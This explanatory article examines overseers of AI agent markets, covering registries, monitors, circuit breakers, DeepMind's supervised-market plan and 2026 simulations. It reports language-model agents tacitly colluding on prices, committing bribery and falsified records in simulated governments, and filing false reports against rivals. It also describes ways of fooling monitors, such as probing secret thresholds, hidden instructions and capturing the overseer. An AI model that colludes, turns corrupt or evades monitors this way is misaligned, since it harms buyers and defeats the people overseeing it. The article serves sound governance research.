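# The Overseer of an AI Agent Network as a Single Point of Failure, Capture or Power

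## What it means to oversee a network of AI agents, and how the overseer can become the danger

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, making payments or sending messages, with limited human direction. An agent network consists of many such agents, often with different owners, that communicate, trade or delegate work to one another. Its overseer is any person, institution or program with authority to register, monitor, restrict or halt the agents. An overseer is useful mainly because some harms arise between agents, where no single owner can detect or stop them. The main danger is that the overseer has power over every agent, so any failure or misuse of that power can affect the whole network.

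Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can interpret instructions and write plans. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study prepared for Australia's industry department (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop that makes such a model an agent. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and feeds back the result, and the model plans again. Two agents form a network once the behaviour of one can affect the other, whether through a message, a shared file or a posted price.

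In a hypothetical online wholesale market for packaging, a few thousand AI agents trade with each other. The purchasing agents belong to food producers, shops and hospitals, and each has a budget and a list of needs. The selling agents belong to manufacturers of boxes and film, and each has instructions to set prices that earn as much as possible. A separate company, the market operator, runs the site.

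The example is invented and somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues interviewed firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. But parts of such a market already exist. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, though people still negotiate for the suppliers, and large retailers use software that adjusts prices in response to competitors many times a day.

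### Registering, monitoring, setting rules and halting

The overseer's first task is to keep a registry, a record of which agents exist, who owns them and which credentials prove their identity. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a public registry of agents whose entries, like those in existing software registries, would need authenticated publishers, signed descriptions and a way to be withdrawn once they are no longer safe. In the packaging market, a seller that could register fifty agents under fifty names could have them vouch for one another and pass for fifty satisfied customers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and the registry prevents it only if every entry can be traced to an accountable owner.

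Monitoring means collecting messages, orders and prices and searching them for signs of trouble. What a monitor can do depends on where it sits in the network. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares several positions for a monitoring program. A gateway that all traffic must pass through can block a harmful message, but it slows every exchange and may become a single point of failure. A listener that receives copies of all traffic adds no delay, but it can raise an alarm only after a message has been sent.

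The operator also sets the rules of entry and conduct. Some prohibit conduct such as price-fixing. Others shape how agents trade by setting a common definition of "delivery", forcing a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting order, or giving human owners a cooling-off period in which they can cancel.

Halting covers everything from suspending one agent to closing the market. A circuit breaker is a rule or mechanism that slows or stops activity when a danger threshold is crossed. Reid and colleagues suggest grading the response, from limits on the rate of trading up to a general pause. They add that participants should not know the exact trigger for a breaker that protects a shared resource, since their agents would otherwise learn to stay just below it. Secrecy is a sensible defense against gaming, but a seller who cannot read the rule can't easily tell whether the overseer applied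 it fairly.

The functions depend on each other. An order to suspend a firm's agents is useless if the registry doesn't show which agents belong to that firm, so whoever controls the registry also has some control over suspensions.

### The case for a monitor with a view of the whole

Suppose each selling agent in the packaging market notices that rivals match its price cuts and usually follow its price rises. Each separately concludes that cutting prices does not pay. Prices gradually rise and stay high, although the agents never discuss them. Any one seller's log shows a series of reasonable decisions. Reid and colleagues, from whom this example is adapted, cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that simpler software already behaves this way. The research found that after stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors,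 although the algorithms had no way to communicate.

A cascade has the same structure and moves faster. It can happen even when every purchasing agent follows its instructions. One manufacturer lowers its price slightly, and hundreds of agents switch to it within a minute. The manufacturer gets more orders than it can handle and raises its price again. The agents then move together to the next cheapest seller, which also raises its price.

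Gosmar and Dahl conclude that an individual agent cannot detect threats that exist only at the level of the system, such as collusion, because it has access only to its own part of the conversation. They propose dedicated monitors, called Sentinel Agents, that report to a Coordinator, which sets policy and can quarantine an offending agent or revoke its access. They also argue that requiring every owner to build its own monitoring would raise the total cost and make protection uneven.

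The visibility argument's claim about where the information lies is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much a monitor can infer from that information. Gosmar and Dahl tested their prototype on single messages and short conversations, and did not test whether it could detect collusion. Matching price rises might come from collusion or from a jump in the cost of cardboard, and a complete record of prices would not by itself show which.

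Someone must be able to combine the records, but that does not show that the same body should also keep the registry, write the rules and hold the power to halt agents. Much of the disagreement about central oversight is over whether the body that sees the combined records must also have those powers.

### How far an organisation's reach extends

Reid and colleagues sort agent networks into three settings, according to how much governance any two agents in them are sure to share.

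Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. A box manufacturer whose own agents handle stock, invoices and complaints can inspect those agents and any helper agents they have started, change their permissions and shut them down.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, as in the packaging market. Each firm governs its own agents but has no authority over anyone else's. Once a seller has accepted a mistaken purchase, the buyer can undo it only through the seller's goodwill, the market's dispute process or the courts. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, compares the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine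 because both countries work within a common framework.

Open environments have no such framework. If a purchasing agent leaves the market to bargain with unknown sellers on the public internet, no authority can require those sellers to carry an identity, no platform between the parties lets anyone monitor the whole network, and no single operator can stop a cascade. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across several platforms. Firms can restrict what their agents do or deal only with agents that meet voluntary standards, but most of the infrastructure for those standards is still immature.

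Agents can also interact outside the network's boundaries. For example, a seller could send a purchasing agent a link that moves their negotiation to an outside channel, where the market's overseer could no longer see it.

An overseer with power over other people's agents therefore appears mainly in the second setting. In the first, the owner oversees its own agents. In the third, somebody would have to create the overseer. Anyone who proposes one, as Google DeepMind researchers have in outlining a supervised agent market, has to specify who would hold its powers.

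### Four ways an overseer can fail the network

Compromise means that an outsider or an agent gains control of the overseer's systems or credentials. An intruder who stole the key that signs registry entries could add a hundred false sellers to the packaging market, and every purchasing agent would accept them as genuine.

Capture happens more slowly, as the overseer comes to serve a particular interest, often that of the parties it oversees, instead of its mandate. If three large manufacturers pay most of the operator's fees, the operator may find reasons to leave their matching price rises alone. The manufacturers have an incentive to seek this leniency because, as Reid and colleagues point out, collusion usually benefits the firms that deploy the agents, while buyers bear the cost.

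Misuse for control occurs when people who lawfully hold the overseer's powers use them for purposes outside its mandate, such as surveillance or excluding rivals. The packaging operator, which reads every bid to detect collusion, could give a supermarket's purchasing plans to its own sales division. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge that people could use their monitors to restrict legitimate expression, and that monitoring can conflict with keeping as little personal data as possible. Stronger passwords would not prevent this misuse, because the people giving the orders are authorized to log in.

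Correlated failure, in which several safeguards or users fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a model, requires no bad intent. If the market's monitor runs on the same language model as most of the selling agents, a disguised instruction that fools the sellers may well fool the monitor too. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that supervisory models in general can inherit the biases of the agents they watch, and that several supervisors can go wrong together. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second overseer therefore adds less protection than it seems to if it runs on similar technology.

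### Two errors of the power to halt

A body that can stop the packaging market can fail to stop it in a real emergency, which lets a cascade continue. It can also stop the market when nothing is wrong, which leaves hospitals without supplies. After a few false alarms, people may stop responding to the alarm.

Gosmar and Dahl measured both errors for single messages by giving their monitor 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all synthetic. With the language model Gemma 4 as its inspector, the monitor missed 81 attacks, about 16%, and flagged 57 harmless messages, about 11%. Half of the test messages were attacks, but the share would be far smaller in a working market. Suppose a market carries 100,000 messages a day and one in a thousand is an attack. At the same error rates, the monitor would catch about 84 of the 100 attacks and raise some 11,400 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in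 a hundred would be real. The false alarm rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, since Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless messages difficult, but an overseer that closed the market at every alarm would still keep it closed almost all the time.

A more sensitive overseer catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. A second model, Qwen3, caught about 40% of attacks in one half of the test set and flagged 1.6% of harmless messages. With lower thresholds, it caught 69% and flagged 4.1%. Requiring agreement reduces both numbers. When Gosmar and Dahl counted a message as an attack only if both Gemma 4 and a set of simple text rules flagged it, false alarms fell from 57 to 23, but attacks caught fell from 419 to 130. The same tradeoff applies to k-of-n rules, under which at least k of n overseers must agree before a halt takes effect.

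The harm each error does depends on the action. Suspending one agent by mistake inconveniences one firm, while wrongly halting the whole market hurts every firm in it, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a market halt.

### Centralised, federated and distributed oversight

Under centralised oversight, one body holds the records and the power to halt. Under federated oversight, several bodies each oversee a part of the network under common rules and recognise one another's decisions. Under distributed oversight, participants or many independent checkers verify and act, and no body has a decisive role. These terms describe who holds the powers, unlike the Australian settings. For example, Reid and colleagues count a marketplace run by a single company as federated governance because many firms' agents meet there on shared terms, but its oversight may be entirely centralised.

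For the packaging market, the choice looks like this:

| Function | Centralised | Federated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | The operator keeps the only registry | Trade associations register their members' agents and accept one another's entries | Owners publish signed records that anyone can verify |
| Monitoring | One monitor receives all messages and orders | Each association watches its own members and passes on warnings | Independent checkers examine a public record of trades |
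| Setting rules | The operator writes the rules | The associations agree on common rules and enforce them separately | Owners adopt voluntary standards and refuse to trade with agents that lack them |
| Halting | The operator can close the market | Each association can suspend its own members' agents | Each owner withdraws, or trading stops when enough checkers agree |

Designers have already tried a wide range of ways to register agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches, including a central directory of tools for agents, Microsoft's managed directory for enterprises, and NANDA, an index that relies on cryptographic checks. *Beyond DNS* (2025), which sets out the NANDA design, allows for registries run by single firms, industry consortia, the public, or combinations of these.

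Opinion differs on how centralised a registry of agents should be. *AgentHub* notes that nearly all mainstream software registries are centralised and expects a centralised registry to be valuable for agents too. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) finds an advantage in federated registries, where one organisation's entries can be blocked without everyone's consent, and describes a distributed directory with no central point of failure. Credentials are harder to withdraw without a central authority, though, because, as Reid and colleagues explain, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check one that it is no longer valid. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

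That difficulty is one example of coordination cost, meaning the delay, expense, inconsistency and missed information that come from dividing oversight. Dividing oversight can also protect against rogue agents. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses groups of agents that can check one another's decisions and finds that defending against k colluding rogue agents requires oversight by k + 1 peers, so two peers can defend against one rogue agent.

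A system can make a different choice for each function. Gosmar and Dahl describe their design as "centralized governance with distributed enforcement", in which the Coordinator sets the policy and monitors placed around the network apply it. The packaging market could leave registration to the trade associations, pool the trading records under one monitor, and require that monitor to get the associations' agreement before closing the market.

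## Google DeepMind's plan for a supervised market of AI agents

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a framework for "distributional AGI safety", a plan for markets in which AI agents would trade under close supervision. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The researchers argue that AGI might not arrive as one system, although safety research has mostly assumed it would.

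Under the researchers' "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general capability could first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might be good at searching records, another at writing software and a third at managing money. An orchestrator, a program that splits up a job and hands out the parts, could combine their skills, or the agents could buy skills from one another directly. The group might also include people, who could supply the legal standing to sign a contract without knowing the group's wider purpose. General capability could emerge gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, and the researchers worry that nobody would recognise it at once.

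The hypothesis is speculative. There are other reasons for supervision, since less capable agents can also collude or cause a cascade, but the hypothesis affects how much power the overseer would need. An overseer needs trading records to look for price-fixing. It would also have to know which agents work together, what each can do and what resources each holds if it were looking for a general capability spread over thousands of agents, and it would need the power to stop the whole group.

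### Four layers of defence

The researchers propose defence in depth, in which several layers of safeguards each catch some of what the others miss.

Market design is the first layer. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment whose only links to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure are monitored channels. The market would reward safe conduct, charge agents for harm they impose on others and record their decisions. Under the baseline agent safety layer, agents would have to meet conditions to enter the market, such as certified resistance to attack, a reliable way for authorised overseers to stop them, and confinement in their own smaller sandboxes. In the monitoring layer, automated tools would track signs of risk and map the links between agents, looking for clusters that "may be solidifying into an intelligence core". Human overseers would investigate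 and intervene. The regulation layer would add liability law, standards, insurance and international agreements.

The researchers suggest that such a market may be easier to govern than a single AGI because transactions between agents are visible, unlike the workings of one large model. That is plausible, but only the overseer would see all the transactions and have the power to act on them.

### The powers the plan would create

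The plan does not name an operator. Suppose the packaging market adopted it, with the company that runs the site in charge.

Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check consequential actions, such as payments, before they took effect. A hospital's purchasing agent could agree on a price for sterile film but could not pay until a person approved the payment. The operator could approve its favoured sellers' deals within seconds and leave rivals' deals in the queue, without formally suspending anyone. Operators of existing marketplaces face similar accusations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites lawsuits alleging that Google's advertising market and Apple's App Store improperly limited communication with users about alternatives.

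The survey also reports that centralised pricing harms sellers when the operator optimises only for overall revenue. This matters because the DeepMind researchers would let the market charge agents for side effects. In one example, an agent that adds text to a shared database pays a fee that rises with the text's similarity to existing entries, so whoever tunes the similarity measure decides who pays.

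Every agent, including those created by other agents, would also need a cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. An agent could not trade without an entry, and its reputation, ownership and role would all depend on that entry. The role would determine which tools and data the agent may use, so an official could cripple an agent by changing its role without changing its identity.

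The researchers call for a "tamper-proof" directory. Cryptography can make it hard to alter an entry unnoticed, but it cannot ensure that the directory's keeper admits honest applicants and rejects dishonest ones. A keeper could exclude a competitor by repeatedly finding fault with its paperwork. The keeper would also know which company is behind each agent, which would make any leaked trading records more revealing.

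Before an agent takes on high-consequence work, it deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If the agent breached trust, an automated response could revoke its credentials, freeze the bond and flag its entire transaction history for investigation. A corrupt operator could use this procedure against any firm, and so could a rival that got false complaints into the system. The researchers require a reputation system that resists manipulation, but they do not design one. A small box maker could lose its right to trade and part of its working capital at once, then have to contest the decision without income. Forfeited bonds would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool, so an operator that ran the pool would gain from guilty findings.

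Payment would often depend on an AI judge. A smart contract, a program that releases money when set conditions hold, can confirm that a deadline has passed but cannot assess the quality of a packaging design. The judge would examine the work and pass or fail it, which would determine whether the contract releases the money. The judge's supplier could bias its verdicts, as could a seller who hides instructions in the delivered file. A biased model could misdirect payments in every contract that relies on it, beyond the limited set of disputes that a biased human arbitrator would hear. The researchers recognise this danger and want independent bodies to provide the judges under strict performance assessments, but they do not say who would carry out the assessments.

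Circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group controlling an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The mildest response would raise particular agents' transaction costs, and the most severe would pause all "non-essential" activity. Somebody would have to decide what is essential, and if the operator put its largest customers' orders in that category, a pause would stop only their competitors. The milder measures may be easier to abuse, because a small increase in one seller's costs attracts little attention and could still make that seller lose every close contest. Agents could also abuse the breakers by staging a burst of activity to get a rival part of the market paused. The idea comes from stock exchanges, where circuit breakers have had mixed results even without sabotage.

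The researchers softened one emergency power after first publication. Their original text allowed the overseer to raise the stake for every interaction to a prohibitive level, "effectively freezing the market". A later revision describes disabling certain high-risk functions or slowing interactions. But the revised plan still includes a system-wide pause among its circuit breakers, so the overseer would keep most of that power.

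### What the researchers concede about capture

Section 3.4.6 of the plan covers the overseer. In the first version, the researchers wrote that their framework "may be envisioned" as having a substantial degree of central infrastructure. In the revision, they wrote that putting the framework into practice requires some central enforcement. They also warned that too much centralisation would create a critical vulnerability, since the market's integrity depends on impartial administration.

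The researchers say that powerful human interests or the patchwork AGI itself could capture the overseer. The captor might then disable the safeguards, bypass them or, in the worst case, use them as weapons. Some of these outcomes would be easier to detect than others. People would notice a disabled circuit breaker at the next cascade. If a bypass exempted only the captor, the breaker would still work for everyone else and pass routine tests. Use of the safeguards as weapons could also be hard to detect, because the overseer could follow every procedure while choosing the wrong targets.

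The monitor is meant to detect dangerous collectives of agents, but such a collective would gain more from capturing the monitor than from controlling any trader. The agents might not have to break in, since DeepMind's researchers warn that agent collectives could manipulate human operators or overload them with information. Reid and colleagues raise a similar concern, including agent populations that capture shared infrastructure among the failures they examine.

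Section 3.4.6 ends with a call for "robust socio-technical solutions" that keep the governors accountable and incorruptible, but it gives no method for doing so. The plan also includes measures against monopoly, which would flag any agent, orchestrator, owner or collective that gathers outsized power, but these do not mention the overseer.

### The remedies and their gaps

Other parts of the plan offer more definite protection. Several independent bodies would have authority to monitor markets, investigate incidents and intervene. Licensed private auditors and insurers would compete to certify compliance with public safety goals. A ledger would record transactions and decisions. Each entry would carry a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would break the links after it.

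The ledger is the strongest of these remedies because it relies least on anyone's good character. It would prevent the packaging operator from quietly changing the record of last week's suspension of a seller. But the operator could have entered a false reason at the time, and the ledger would not include the phone call in which a large manufacturer asked for the suspension. Someone outside the company would also have to keep copies of the fingerprints, or the operator could rebuild the whole chain.

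The value of having several overseers depends on what happens when they disagree. If any one of them can halt the market, someone who wants a halt needs to control only the weakest overseer. If a halt requires all of them to agree, controlling one is enough to prevent it. The researchers leave open which rule would apply, who would appoint and pay the overseers, who would keep the directory, how long a halt could last and where a suspended owner could appeal. They ask for safe procedures to resume an agent's work after an unwarranted interruption, but restarting the agent would not compensate its owner for lost trade.

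The researchers acknowledge that many of their measures remain undeveloped and present the paper as a call to action. A research agenda can reasonably leave such questions for later, but someone would have to answer them before anyone could run a market on this plan.

### Secret triggers and accountability

Like Reid and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers would keep the exact trigger conditions secret so that agents could not stay just below the limit. They would also vary the conditions over time.

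Secrecy alone would not stop this for long. Suppose the breaker slows any agent that places more than a certain number of orders a minute, and the limit is between 1 and 1,000. An agent that tested the middle of the remaining range each time would find the limit in about ten attempts. The operator would have to keep moving the limit or penalize each attempt.

A moving limit makes abuse much harder to prove. Suppose the packaging operator suspends a small seller for an hour while a larger rival with similar volumes keeps trading. When the seller asks why, the operator replies that a confidential indicator crossed the limit in force at that moment. An honest operator and a corrupt one would give the same reply. Comparing suspensions with other sellers would hardly help, since some hidden rule would fit almost any pattern.

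Keeping the limits secret also creates inside information. An employee who knows them could tell one trader how far it can safely go. The operator would have to hide the limits from the agents' owners as well, because an owner who knew them could tell its agent. But the owners are the people best placed to complain.

The researchers compare their hidden conditions to financial audits, but the comparison supports a narrower kind of secrecy. An auditor may conceal which invoices she will inspect, but the company still knows the accounting rules it must follow. The packaging operator could likewise publish the conduct that justifies a suspension and conceal only when and where it checks. This would suit offences that a rule can describe, such as false registration. It would help less with cascades, because the rule there is the number itself and publishing the rule would reveal it.

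For those cases, the operator could record a fingerprint of each secret rule in the ledger before the rule took effect, and show the rule itself to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could then check every suspension against the rule in force at the time. The plan includes a ledger and independent overseers but does not combine them this way. Even then, sellers would have to trust a reviewer whose reasons they could not fully see, so the reviewer would have to be someone the operator neither chose nor paid.

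### Layers that share an operator

The researchers expect layered defences to be robust if the components' failures are "largely uncorrelated". If four layers each independently missed one attack in ten, only one attack in ten thousand would get past them all. But the plan does not require different organisations to run the layers, and without that requirement the failures may well be correlated.

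If the packaging operator keeps the directory, certifies agents and runs the monitor, a manufacturer that captured the operator could obtain a false registration, an undeserved safety certificate and a monitor that ignores its agents. An intruder who stole the password of an administrator with enough access could do the same. A single failure would then defeat all three of the market's internal layers of defence, leaving only outside regulation.

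Separate operators would only partly solve the problem. The plan's monitoring tools would use data generated by the market's systems, and outside investigators would probably start from the same logs. An operator that could falsify those logs as it created them could therefore mislead both the monitor and the regulator without controlling either.

A more independent arrangement would need evidence that doesn't come from the operator. One option is for buyers and sellers to send their own copies of each trade to the monitor, which would compare them with the operator's records. This would add expense and delay, and it would fail if both parties to a trade lied, but it would expose an operator that altered honest traders' records. Putting the directory and the breaker under separate control would also slow the response to a real cascade, because suspensions depend on the directory.

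### The earlier plan of September 2025

Three months earlier, several of the same researchers had proposed dividing power somewhat differently. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described a hybrid system with three tiers. AI overseers would watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. A separate automated system would adjudicate the flagged cases and could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

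The paper's recommendations reduce this to two tiers. Automated protocols freeze an agent or quarantine a transaction as soon as the AI overseers detect a problem, and human reviewers handle the difficult cases afterwards. This is faster, but it loses a useful check from the three-tier version, in which the program that raises the alarm does not also decide whether to impose the hold.

Both versions let software determine which cases reach a person. A small firm with a frozen account could wait indefinitely if the system classed its case as routine. Still, a temporary hold is milder than losing a bond because of an AI overseer's finding, as in the December plan.

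The two papers differ more sharply on identity. The December plan has a central directory, while Tomašev and colleagues suggested decentralised identifiers, which an agent or its owner controls "without reliance on a central authority". The simplest kind comes directly from the agent's cryptographic key and needs no registration, so no directory keeper could delete it or charge for it. But one person could create thousands of these identifiers, so they also suggested requiring proof of personhood for certain benefits, such as an initial allocation of currency. A user might have to scan an iris or show connections to people the system has already verified. Whoever runs those checks can exclude people from the benefits.

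Central power could also return through the law. Tomašev and colleagues envisage regulators that can revoke credentials, and they mention possibly outlawing trade with unregistered agents. An owner would then keep its identifier but lose the right to use it in the market. Decentralised identity, which protects against a keeper who deletes or withholds names, does not protect against an authority that controls permission to trade.

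The September paper offers a better defence against surveillance by recommending zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A hospital's agent could prove that it had enough money for an order without disclosing its budget. The operator would never receive the budget, so it could not leak or sell it. The December plan's list of safeguards includes no equivalent, and its emphasis on tracking resources and information flows would push an operator to collect more data. The designers of a market that used both approaches would have to decide which facts the monitor needs to detect collusion or a dangerous collective.

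### Later proposals to divide the overseer's power

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for agent economies and discusses the patchwork hypothesis. It acknowledges that its checks on individual agents cannot guarantee that a group of them will behave safely, and it lists detecting distributed AGI as an extension still to be built. Its separation of powers might restrain an abusive overseer, but the overseer could still miss distributed AGI, the danger that led the DeepMind researchers to propose so much monitoring.

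In *AgentCity* (2026), another design based on separated powers, five human adjudicators decide all changes to the constitutional settings by majority vote. Three people could therefore change the rules of a large agent economy. The paper acknowledges this concentration of power and leaves open who would govern the adjudicators, who are held accountable mainly through public records and social sanction. It also warns that agents could pursue harmful goals while their records appeared to comply with the constitution. DeepMind's ledger has the same weakness. The paper's planned experiments had not taken place, so its safety claims remain hypotheses.

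*Governance by Design* (2026) calls this the "governance-of-governance" problem and suggests partial responses, including outside standards bodies and sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Under a sunset clause, the packaging operator would have to defend its record to keep its power to halt trading. The clause's value would depend on who voted on the renewal. If the three largest manufacturers held most of the votes, they would have another way to put pressure on the operator.

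## Simulated markets and governments run by AI agents

DeepMind's plan and most of the later proposals are untested designs. In 2026, three research teams simulated a market, a government or a small workplace run by AI agents. The market's overseer was an ordinary program that applied fixed rules. In the government and the workplace, AI agents held office and could abuse their powers.

### Two firms that divide a market

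The market experiment grew out of DeepMind's plan. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable agents may ignore written instructions when they gain by doing so, so the rules should be kept outside the agents, with consequences for breaking them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*.

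Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. The firms could not message each other, but each saw prices, quantities, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes for later rounds.

Firms in such a market can collude without any agreement if each keeps to one product. The experiment follows one from 2024 by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a product was $100 minus half the number of units sold. For example, the first firm might make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the second firm's costs are the reverse. If each firm chooses its most profitable response to the other, it makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both prices settle near $63, and each firm earns about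 $1,444 a round. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own output. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, each earns $1,800, and buyers get fewer units at a higher price of $70.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two measures of how far each run departed from the equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if the two firms split it equally and 1 if one firm sells all of it. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. The researchers combined these measures into a collusion tier from 0 to 4. Tier 0 means that neither measure is higher than in the equilibrium, and tier 4 means severe collusion, which would include the complete division in the example.

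### Public rules and automatic sanctions

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, which had no governance, the agents received only an instruction to maximise long-run profit. In the second, they also received written principles that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and a warning that someone might monitor their decisions. In the third, an enforcer could punish them.

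The enforcer has two parts, and neither uses a language model. A detector called the Oracle checks the quantities each round for four signs: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' output staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising. It opens a case when the signs cross fixed thresholds.

The second part, the Controller, applies a public rule file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm can go from good standing to a warning, then to fines, then to a suspension of, for example, five rounds. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that stops specialising can earn credits that reduce its fines and can return to good standing. The Controller can impose only what the file lists. It records each step in a log that it can add to but not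 edit, and each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the rule file.

The enforcer leaves output decisions to the firms, except that a suspended firm must produce nothing. Each round, both firms see their own status and penalties, the other firm's status, and advice on how to recover. Collusion stops paying once

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is about $356 a round. If the enforcer acted on collusion half the time, the sanction would have to cost at least $711. One fine at the lowest rate would cost a colluding firm $630, so it would be enough only if the probability were at least 56%.

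### A large drop in collusion

The researchers paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

| Outcome | No governance | Written principles | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
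| Runs with strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The enforcer lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Runs of the same pairing share models and instructions, so the 90 runs are not independent. The researchers therefore also ran a test that counts each pairing once, which gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings. Written principles had mixed effects, lowering the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

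The threat of punishment alone was rarely enough, and the enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The enforcer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the enforcer punishes concentration and specialisation, which the collusion tier also measures. The enforcer's notices advised firms to diversify, and a firm that did so would score better whether or not it competed harder. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that an index of market outcomes also cannot distinguish a cartel that its members enforce from a pattern that merely resembles one. Its test forces one agent to deviate and examines how the others respond, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not do. They did find that the firms' total profits were about 16% lower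 with the enforcer than with no governance. This suggests that the firms competed more, but fines may account for part of the drop.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of punishment. Agents under the enforcer received new feedback and advice every round, while agents with written principles received the same text each time. A condition with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

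### No test of a faulty enforcer

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues never tested a faulty or biased enforcer. The detector always read the true quantities, the Controller applied the same rules to both firms, and nobody tried to tamper with the detector or the Controller. In early trials, the researchers compared versions with different fines and credits and dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then settled on one version and collected new runs for the main results. They set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, but do not report how many sanctions fell on firms that were competing independently. They leave gaming of the thresholds to future work.

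The log's fingerprints have the same limit as DeepMind's ledger. They would expose a later change to the rule file, but not an exemption in the original file or false quantities fed to the detector.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a system that let agents report one another and removed any agent that was reported. Misaligned agents filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of three simulated settings the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones. Tracking each agent's reliability and increasing the penalties for repeated false reports made this abuse less effective.

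*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a captured legal system. A language model played a company and three workers, and a language model also ran the legal system they lived under. In one condition, any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. Across six runs, the workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits, compared with 7 under the honest system, while the company's lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3. The researchers built the bias in, so the experiment doesn't show how capture begins, and six runs is very few. But if sellers in the packaging market reacted the same way, a captured operator would receive fewer complaints than an honest one, and the number of complaints would be a misleading way to judge it.

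### AI agents in government office

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play the institutions of a government, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, each with its own goals and powers. A separate program, the Game Master, passed messages between the agents, decided what happened when their actions conflicted and updated the simulated world. It did not introduce corrupt events of its own.

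The researchers used three templates and stress that none represents a real country. The "communist" template has 21 offices, a concentrated executive and central planning. The "socialist" template has 23 offices, including an elected executive, a parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council. The "federal" template has 28 offices, with separate branches of government, independent agencies and an audit office. They ran each of six models under every template, usually ten times, but eight to twelve times for GPT-5 Mini.

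A seventh model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts in segments. It looked for abuse of power for private benefit, such as bribery, falsified records or blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed the judge's thresholds for confidence and seriousness. A stricter measure, severe core corruption, required a more serious case of direct abuse such as theft or bribery. The table shows the share of runs with severe core corruption in brackets.

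| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.5% (50.0%) | 30.0% (10.0%) | 75.0% (16.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% (10.0%) | 10.0% (0.0%) | 80.0% (40.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100.0% (60.0%) | 70.0% (30.0%) | 90.0% (50.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0% (70.0%) | 100.0% (80.0%) | 90.0% (70.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0% (100.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% (80.0%) | 100.0% (50.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) |

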